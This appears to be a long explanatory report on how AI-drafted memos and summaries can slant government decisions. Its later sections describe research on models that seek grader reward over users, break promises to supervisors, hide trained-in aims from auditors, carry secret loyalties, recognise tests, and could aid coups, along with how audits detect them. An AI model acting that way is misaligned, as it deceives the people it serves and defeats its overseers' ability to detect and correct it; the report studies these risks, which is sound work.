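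Race made little difference. The model leaned toward prosecution throughout, even when the request came from the defence, the evidence was weak or the police had broken the law. Favouring prosecution when a defence lawyer asks is almost the opposite of sycophancy, since the lawyer wants reasons to drop the case.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because Pulvino and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. They expect newer models to have different leanings, and suggest that a model with a weaker leaning toward prosecution might be more sensitive to names that hint at race, but they did not test this. Their method is still more useful than their results, because the flawed police reports gave them cases in which they knew what a good memo should say.

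Policy questions seldom have a known answer, so Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, compared models' choices with actual public spending. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany, six times for each country, for a total of 48 budgets. Pensions take 40 to 45 per cent of social spending in Europe, but the models gave them an average of about 15 per cent. The models gave housing between 8 and 9 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent in reality. They attribute this to the models reflecting public debate, in which housing gets more attention than its share of the budget would suggest.

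The form the models had to fill in could explain part of this more simply. It had 72 lines, including some for education, legal aid and the environment, which barely figure in the spending data used for comparison. Five lines were for pensions and older people, and seven were for housing. Splitting the money evenly across the lines would have given pensions 7 per cent, close to GPT-4o's figure, and housing 10 per cent, close to the average across the models. The layout probably pulled the models towards an even split, although Claude gave pensions 26 per cent in Spain. An official who lists the options for a model may shape its advice in the same way.

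Current spending isn't necessarily right either, and a government may want to spend less on pensions. But a draft budget that cut pensions' share of spending by more than half would be a drastic proposal, and its reader should know that. Comparing drafts from several models would not have revealed the problem, since all four erred in the same direction.

In repeated runs of the same request, DeepSeek allocated anywhere from 7 to 24 per cent of the Spanish budget to health. When answers vary this much by chance, different answers for two politicians prove little unless the tester repeats each request many times.

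A fixed lean can also take the form of stock reasoning. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked for the reasons behind each one. They ran every request five times, and another model scored the 450 answers against the official explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged 3.8 to 4.0.

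The models did best on routine laws, such as those that put European Union directives into effect. They did worst on unusual political projects, such as reserving money for one religious institution, where they gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual ones. Claude Haiku often produced the right kinds of argument but with less accurate details, including invented article numbers.

The scores probably overstate how well the models did. The judge never gave less than 3 and tended to score longer answers higher. An official explanation may also leave out a government's real motive, so a model's answer could match it closely and still mislead a legislator. As with the humanities grants, a model will give reasons to an official who asks for them, whether or not anyone actually had those reasons.

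### From a slanted answer to a decision

Testers see both answers in a pair, but an official normally sees only one. Researchers can't tell how often the slant reaches a real memo, because governments rarely release officials' prompts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the chatbot his ideas and asks for two or three more, usually over four or five rounds. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

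Wildberger's method resembles the condition in which Fu and colleagues found many more omissions, because the model receives the user's opinion before it answers. But he may also ask for objections, and his officials may supply what the chatbot leaves out. A test of the model can't show whether either happens, or whether he would have decided differently with a better answer. Researchers have to test people to learn how readers respond to slanted text.

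The size of a slant in a test is also a poor guide to the harm it would do. Finance officials would immediately spot a Spanish budget that gave 8 per cent to pensions, and it would never reach a minister. But a medium-confidence claim that the evidence favours strong regulation could pass every stage of clearance, particularly if all its readers already agreed with it.

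## What AI summaries leave out and how readers respond

Researchers can test a summary more directly than an answer to a policy question, because they can compare it with the document it condenses. They can also test whether readers make different decisions after reading the summary than after reading the document. Most studies have done only one of these, and very few have used officials as the readers.

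### Company reports cut to twenty points

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had AI models summarise 300 written reviews of quarterly results from large American companies and 297 transcripts of calls where executives discussed their results with investors. The models cut each document to 20 bullet points, about 4 per cent of its length.

Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the investor. Each read either the full text or the bullet points and estimated the chances that the company's shares would fall, stay roughly level or rise over the next quarter. Lee and colleagues counted a decision as changed if the most likely outcome differed between the two versions. A model may also change its answer when it rereads the same text, so they measured that too.

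| What the investor model read | Decisions changed, written reviews | Decisions changed, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| 20 points with one important fact in each | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| 20 points that kept the context of each fact | 21.2% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 mini wrote these summaries. Not counting changes that came from rereading alone, its plain summaries changed the decision for roughly a quarter of the reviews and a fifth of the calls. When two models summarised the same document, their summaries led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

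Lee and colleagues split the written reviews into single facts to find out what the summaries had left out. Headline facts, such as a rise in sales, gave the main signal. Context facts helped the reader interpret it, for instance by showing that the rise came from a one-off order. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the reviews but only 9 per cent in the summaries. Like some of the president's daily briefs on Iraq, the summaries kept the main points but left out reasons for doubt. When the researchers put missing context back into summaries that had changed the decision, 37 per cent of the decisions changed back. Adding the same number of random or routine facts reversed only 16 to 19 per cent.

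In one call, Lockheed Martin managers said nobody could yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project, and warned that older programmes might cause further problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary listed munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Gemini gave a neutral forecast after reading the full transcript but a positive one after reading the summary.

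The instructions caused part of the loss. The plain prompt required exactly one fact per bullet point, so each caveat took up one of the 20 places that could have gone to a headline. The other prompt called for the comparison or caveat that gave each figure its meaning, and described the decision the reader had to make. It helped considerably with the written reviews but hardly at all with the calls. An official who asks for "the five key facts" is using something close to the plain prompt.

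No people took part in this experiment, and a human investor who knew the company might have noticed what the summaries left out. A decision that matched the full text was also not necessarily a good one.

### Doubts that turn into facts

Summaries of science often leave out the limits on a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. One of the original studies found that specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

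Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ reliably from the originals in breadth. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Some of the changes were slight. Peters and Chin-Yee counted one summary as broadened when almost its only fault was changing "was associated" to "is associated".

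Losing a single word can matter more in hospital notes, because "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 phrases of this kind in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three models summarise the documents for the next clinician. The summaries left out about half of the conditions. About 40 per cent of those that remained had lost their qualifying words and read as definite, while about 2 per cent had become more doubtful. The exact rates are uncertain because software matched the phrases, and human reviewers found that it had extracted only 82 per cent of a sample correctly.

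One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right level of certainty 78 per cent of the time when Du and colleagues asked it directly. It therefore dropped many doubts it could have recognised, perhaps because a short, fluent summary has little room for them. Spoken doubts may be even easier to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese videos, found that compression mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones survived better. An AI summary may therefore be more likely to drop an official's doubt if they say "I'm not sure about this" in a meeting than if they write that the evidence is limited.

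Current models still overstate their evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They compared each conclusion with the full text of the cited documents. They counted a conclusion as materially overstated if it left out a condition or a contrary finding that would have changed its main message.

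Every system materially overstated at least 22 per cent of its conclusions on every set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated about half of its conclusions, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85 to 93 per cent. An AI judge gave these scores, and a human checker agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the true rates may be lower.

GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited, working mostly from short search excerpts, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 per cent. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both.

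| Conditions | GPT-5.6 Luna: conclusions materially overstated | Claude Sonnet 5: conclusions materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The wording of the instructions seems to matter. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. When Du and colleagues told models to preserve uncertain statements, the share of them that became definite in summaries fell from about 40 per cent to between 24 and 29 per cent. The two studies used different models, but a department would probably do better to specify what a summary must keep than to ask for accuracy in general.

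Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more overstatement when the question was which of two approaches was more promising. Such questions presuppose that one option is better, as do many questions ministers ask.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and found fewer fabrications in them, though it questions some of the studies' methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 75 answers about cancer research papers with no distortions. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones, and all the models tended to omit the same information.

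### A change of tone and a decision to buy

A summary can also keep the facts and change their tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models were small or old even then: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86 per cent of cases.

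Most of these summaries had shifted to or from a neutral tone, and few had reversed completely. A single label is also a crude description of a text that mixes praise with complaints, as a peer reviewer objected. In December 2025 Alessa, Somane and colleagues published a revised version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which put the average at 26.42 per cent. Newer models had raised the average. Alessa and colleagues told their reviewers that one of them, Qwen3 4B, changed the tone of 45.9 per cent of the interviews.

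The revised study also had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the originals. The university describes summary readers as "32% more likely to buy", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60 per cent in relative terms.

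For the reader test, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. In the first version of the study, only about 2 per cent of the review summaries made that change, and the most common change was to tone down praise. The test therefore shows that a badly slanted summary can change a reader's choice, but an ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

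### When the assistant finishes the sentence

Slanted suggestions can also influence the person writing the memo. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that those with a biased AI writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

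Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) first described a larger pair of later experiments, with 2,582 participants, in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. People wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an assistant, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested how to continue their sentences. In a survey afterwards, participants' opinions had moved toward the assistant's by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Opinions moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

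Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that most participants did not notice the bias in the autocomplete suggestions, and that telling them about it before or after the task did not reduce its effect on their opinions. An official who drafts with a biased assistant could therefore adopt the biased view before anyone else reads the memo, and then sincerely defend the draft when finance officials object.

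### Chatbots that argue a case

In the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they filled their answers with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than a short written message from the same model, so a memo would probably persuade an official less than a conversation with the model that drafted it.

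Chatbots had smaller effects on voters whose opinions were already firm. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points.

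Those chatbots had open instructions to persuade, which a department would not give its drafting tool. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, describes a task closer to an official's work. In the study, 299 Americans, about half from each main party, played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed the budget with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. They tended to move money in the direction the chatbot favoured, even when it leaned against their own party.

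Warnings sometimes help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased against their party. This warning gave them a partisan reason to resist, which may explain why it worked when the warnings about the writing assistant did not. The warning also had a drawback, because the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists. A warning on every AI-written memo could likewise make ministers distrust the accurate ones.

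### Experiments with officials

Almost all of these participants were members of the public. Very few experiments have tested officials, and the ones closest to using a decision memo used text written by people or predictions from an algorithm. Paul Lushenko has surveyed senior American officers about their trust in military AI, but an officer's trust in a weapon is little evidence of how that officer would read a slanted report.

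*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it among 1,345 Dutch civil servants in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). The civil servants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

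In an earlier round with ordinary citizens, participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

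This result is encouraging about one form of automation bias, but the experiment compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so it would have come out the same if officials trusted both too readily. The experiment also used a prediction labelled as a machine's, whereas AI text in a memo usually reaches the minister under a colleague's name.

Officials are open to framing by people. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found that staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department made different choices when the same outcomes were presented as losses instead of gains. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported strong framing effects among serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and concluded that politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement as other people. Neither experiment used AI, but there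 is no obvious reason why readers would resist a framing better because a model wrote it.

### Whether expertise protects the reader

A senior official who has worked on hospitals for twenty years might see through a slanted memo that would fool a member of the public. Medical experiments partly support this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent and 46 per cent of the time, so experience prevented many errors, but wrong suggestions still often misled them.

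The radiologists could also see the image, whereas a minister may see only the memo. Expertise helps with an omission only if the reader knows enough to ask about what is missing. For example, an official who had run a similar trial might ask about comparison districts.

Experts can't count on noticing that AI wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working toward a doctorate. The readers were confident in their guesses but could not reliably tell which abstracts AI had written or edited. They gave the best ratings to abstracts written by people and edited by AI, and the worst to those AI had written alone. Many decision memos are probably also written by people and edited by AI. The experiment measured only how readers rated the abstracts, so it can't show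 whether the edited versions misled them.

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians evidence to interpret. The politicians tended to misread evidence that contradicted their existing attitudes, and giving them more evidence made those attitudes more influential. A politician with strong opinions would resist a memo that leaned the other way but might accept one that leaned toward what they already believed, which is the kind sycophantic models tend to produce.

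### When a memo passes several readers

A small average shift in opinion changes few decisions directly. Suppose a minister approves every proposal she rates 50 or more on a 100-point scale of support, and her ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A slant that adds 4 points, about the effect on likely Trump voters, changes her decision only on proposals that would have scored between 46 and 50, or 4 in every 100. The share would be higher if officials had already settled the easy cases and sent her mostly close ones.

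Other officials may correct the slant in an AI-drafted memo before it reaches the minister. Banuri and colleagues found that discussion could reduce some of the biases they had measured in policy staff. But if three officials read only the memo and approve it, the minister may take their agreement as extra evidence, even though all three relied on the same memo.

A briefing may become less accurate if successive readers use AI to shorten or polish it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion built up when models repeatedly translated the same text, and that restrictive instructions limited it. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), messages that AI agents passed along a chain drifted faster when the researchers removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

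Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested the possible causes of this loss separately. Eight AI agents took turns playing a game with hidden rules, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain did only about as well as a single agent with a full memory had done after four rounds. The loss disappeared when each new agent received the complete record, so the change of agent did not cause it. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of what the chain had lost in the games where it lost most.

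These percentages may not apply to a department, because the agents had to work out rules for themselves, while officials mostly pass on facts that someone has already found. But a department can still use the same remedy. If the minister's private office wants five bullet points on the buses, its staff can write them from the evaluation instead of the memo.

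## Whose interests an AI adviser may serve: Grok in the Oval Office and planted aims

When a leader questions a chatbot directly, no official has drafted, checked or cleared the answer. President Trump reportedly did this in December 2025, when he spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Cortellessa (2026) disclosed the session ten months later in *What Trump Has Built*, a profile for *TIME*.

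### What Trump asked

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *TIME*'s account of a "clandestine" meeting between Musk and Trump in the Oval Office. Trump asked Grok about his presidency, his legacy, and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. The next month Trump ordered the raid that captured Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told *TIME* that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

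The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that *TIME* included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. Nobody has published a transcript, and the official's summary is a single sentence from a session of several hours. Grok may have added a warning about what would follow Maduro's capture that the official left out.

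The only question *TIME* reported about Venezuela was how people would react, not whether to act. Other accounts went further. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) raised that possibility in its headline, and two members of Congress wrote that Trump had sought the chatbot's advice on carrying out his duties.

The timing also makes it unlikely that Grok gave Trump the idea. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, said after the raid that it had taken months of planning and rehearsal. A president can still cancel a planned operation, so the answer might have removed a last doubt. But Trump could have heard the same thing from almost anyone who followed Venezuela, since the opposition's tallies from the 2024 election showed Maduro losing by about two to one. Outsiders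 can't tell whether a more pessimistic answer would have stopped him.

The session may have affected Trump's trust in Grok more than it affected the raid. He seems to have judged the chatbot by one prediction, which was easy because some Venezuelans were almost certain to celebrate. Predicting who would govern afterwards or whether the army would resist was much harder.

### Official and private conversations

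In late October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to Trump about the session. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps its prompts and the answers (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They also asked about contracts with AI suppliers, security and any past incidents. They argued that these conversations are presidential records, which belong to the public under a 1978 law.

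As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could request information but not compel anyone to provide it. Their party takes control of the House in January 2027, and its committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas, though these will help only if someone saved the conversation.

German ministries have avoided the question by defining official use narrowly. The digital ministry denied that Karsten Wildberger had used chatbots as minister, although he had described long sessions with them to *Die Zeit*. The research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The Chancellery missed the deadline for a request about Chancellor Friedrich Merz. He had said in a speech that he was astonished by what an AI tool offered for a pension bill, "even down to specific wording".

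Wildberger and his ministry could both be telling the truth if the ministry counts organising his thoughts as a private activity. But, as AlgorithmWatch objects, it is hard to see how a digital minister's thoughts about digital policy could be private. If they do count as private, disclosure law won't cover the conversations most likely to influence him.

Some of this use is harmless. Britain's technology secretary put seven questions to ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on and what digital inclusion means. He also asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and the answer could shape policy. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he asked chatbots for a second opinion, including whether he should think the complete opposite. This is safer, provided that his first opinion didn't come from a chatbot.

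### Changing the instructions

The company that makes a chatbot can slant its answers without retraining it, through the system prompt. These are standing instructions that the model processes before every conversation and that users normally don't see. In 2025, a few lines in Grok's system prompt changed its behaviour considerably.

| Month | What happened | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee had added it without approval |
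| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions |
| July | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | An update had activated old instructions, including one not to fear offending the "politically correct" |

xAI reversed each change and began publishing Grok's instructions after the second. But it also changed them on purpose. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that by July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, so the company could shift Grok's politics but not control them precisely.

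Another slant arose without any instruction. In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said it had not intended this behaviour, which it attributed to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Musk had publicly called Maduro a dictator in 2024. If Grok looked up Musk's views before it answered Trump, it would have found support for what it wrote. Nobody has shown that it looked them up, and the answer itself is no evidence of Musk's influence, because many other sources described Maduro the same way.

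People noticed the changes in 2025 quickly because Grok posts publicly on X, Musk's social network, where many users could compare its replies. A president alone with a chatbot would not have other users' replies to compare. A government version that leaned slightly toward its maker's view of tariffs or satellite contracts could go unnoticed for much longer than one that praised Hitler.

### The rules on "unbiased" AI

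The American government has rules against this kind of slant. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. A model's answers must indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into them unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance on 11 December, the same month as Trump's session with Grok.

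The requirement on uncertainty would be valuable in a drafting tool, since AI summaries often drop caveats. But the guidance relies heavily on the companies it is meant to restrain. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor's own evaluation could reveal an accidental bias, but a company that had biased its model on purpose would be unlikely to report it.

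Neutrality is also hard to define, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out. An administration that cancelled humanities grants for any connection with DEI might consider a model neutral even if its opponents would call it slanted.

Grok has been the main test of how strictly officials apply the rules. In February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 civic groups wrote to the budget office for the third time, asking it to remove Grok from federal agencies. They argued that its racist, conspiratorial and false answers were "patently incompatible" with the administration's requirements. Wilkinson reports that in October the health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office were using Grok to varying degrees, and that the agriculture department was sponsoring its application for a higher security clearance.

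### Pleasing the grader

A developer can also bias a model unintentionally. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

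In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users by giving it false beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote code in the style the grader preferred in its own training documents, the model was following the grader and not the users. They ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users.

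Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. How the model weighed users against OpenAI's leadership changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Højmark and colleagues then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

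| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. When it learned from documents that the grader wanted honesty, it almost stopped lying, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished at any cost. The model's honesty seems to have depended on what it expected would earn a high score.

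This evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. Nobody has run the same experiment on decision memos. But if a grader had given high scores to short, confident reports, a model that had learned to seek those scores might keep writing such reports even for a minister who asked to see the doubts. A sycophantic model would at least adapt to the minister, whereas this one would follow the preferences built into a scoring program unknown to her.

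Asking the model about its loyalties would not reliably show whose interests it serves. When researchers described the conflict openly, some models identified the scenario as a test, and one sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward this. The false-belief method is harder to game, but it requires permission to retrain the model.

### Searching for a planted aim

Auditors can practise on a *planted aim*, a hidden objective that researchers train into a model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained to seek high scores from the systems that rated it, even when users would not want the result. For example, it had learned that those systems supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its aim.

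Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim. Those three had the training data and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The fourth team could only ask the model questions. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary by the American think tank FAI, points out that most outside auditors have no more access than that team.

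FAI presents both the weights and the training data as necessary, but a later audit of the same model succeeded without the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an AI agent that identified the cause of the behaviour using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The agent still needed access to the model's internals, and the translations contained invented details. An auditor can check the conversation to catch a false statement about what the user wrote, but has no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. The researchers knew the agent was right because they already knew which aim the model had, but a government auditing a commercial product would not know this in advance.

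In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily disclose. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any of the ten was right.

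| What the agent could do | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 36% |
| Also make it continue pieces of raw text | 58% |
| Also make it write the user's next message | 53% |
| Also write the beginning of its reply | 52% |
| Also alter its internal activity to make it more honest | 22% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second model also helped by generating many different prompts. Surprisingly, looking inside the models did not work better. Honesty steering worsened the results because it produced false reports of faults, and the agent wasted time on them.

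Results varied widely between models. One was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws, as it often would in a policy department. Chat alone exposed this in one of 16 audits, while two of the other tools each exposed it in 15. Audits of the models best trained to hide their behaviour succeeded only 22 per cent of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

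Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked for Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this until it made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users from Anthropic. A drafting tool that favoured one minister's office could seem fair to a tester who logged in as someone from outside that office.

A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might follow up clues better and achieve higher rates today. The rates could also be lower for real hidden aims, because Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops over a whole training run.

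### What a government buyer could inspect

Most government buyers have the same limited access as the team that failed. Officials use Copilot, Gemini or ChatGPT through a chat window, so they can't give the model raw text or write the beginning of its reply. The supplier keeps the weights and the training data. The 2025 executive order lets American vendors demonstrate compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and it discourages agencies from demanding weights where they can avoid it.

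A very large customer such as the Pentagon might negotiate more access. A government can also choose a model whose weights anyone can download. Switzerland built its assistant GovGPT on Meta's Llama, according to AlgorithmWatch. Swiss officials could therefore use many of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried on a Llama model, though they would still lack most of the training data.

Suppliers can't easily check how governments use their models either. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which notes that government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data. The supplier may therefore never see the conversation in which an official uses a model to slant a memo. An official may also miss a slant that the supplier has built into the model, because the resulting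 memo can look plausible.

### The case for worrying about secret loyalties

A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests and hidden this from its users and auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that technical researchers should prioritise secret loyalties because public scrutiny can restrain only the loyalties people know about. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes the worst case, in which military robots pass every security test and later seize power for the head of the AI project that built them.

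A memo-writing model could serve its beneficiary less dramatically, through how it frames information and what it leaves out. FAI argues that because many offices use the same few models, a company could gain great influence through small nudges repeated across the government.

FAI is most concerned about loyalty to the executive branch. The agencies able to evaluate the models belong to that branch, which also awards AI contracts, licenses exports of advanced chips and enforces competition law. A company might therefore build the administration's preferences into its models without being told to, much as analysts working on Iraq may have leaned toward the answers their leaders wanted. FAI wants Congress to create an independent evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. This would remove the conflict of interest, but an evaluator without access to the models' weights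 would still miss a great deal.

Experiments suggest that a narrow loyalty is feasible. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites 2026 work by Lamerton and Roger, who trained versions of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 to favour a chosen beneficiary under particular conditions. Auditors who could only query the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when they knew roughly what kind to look for.

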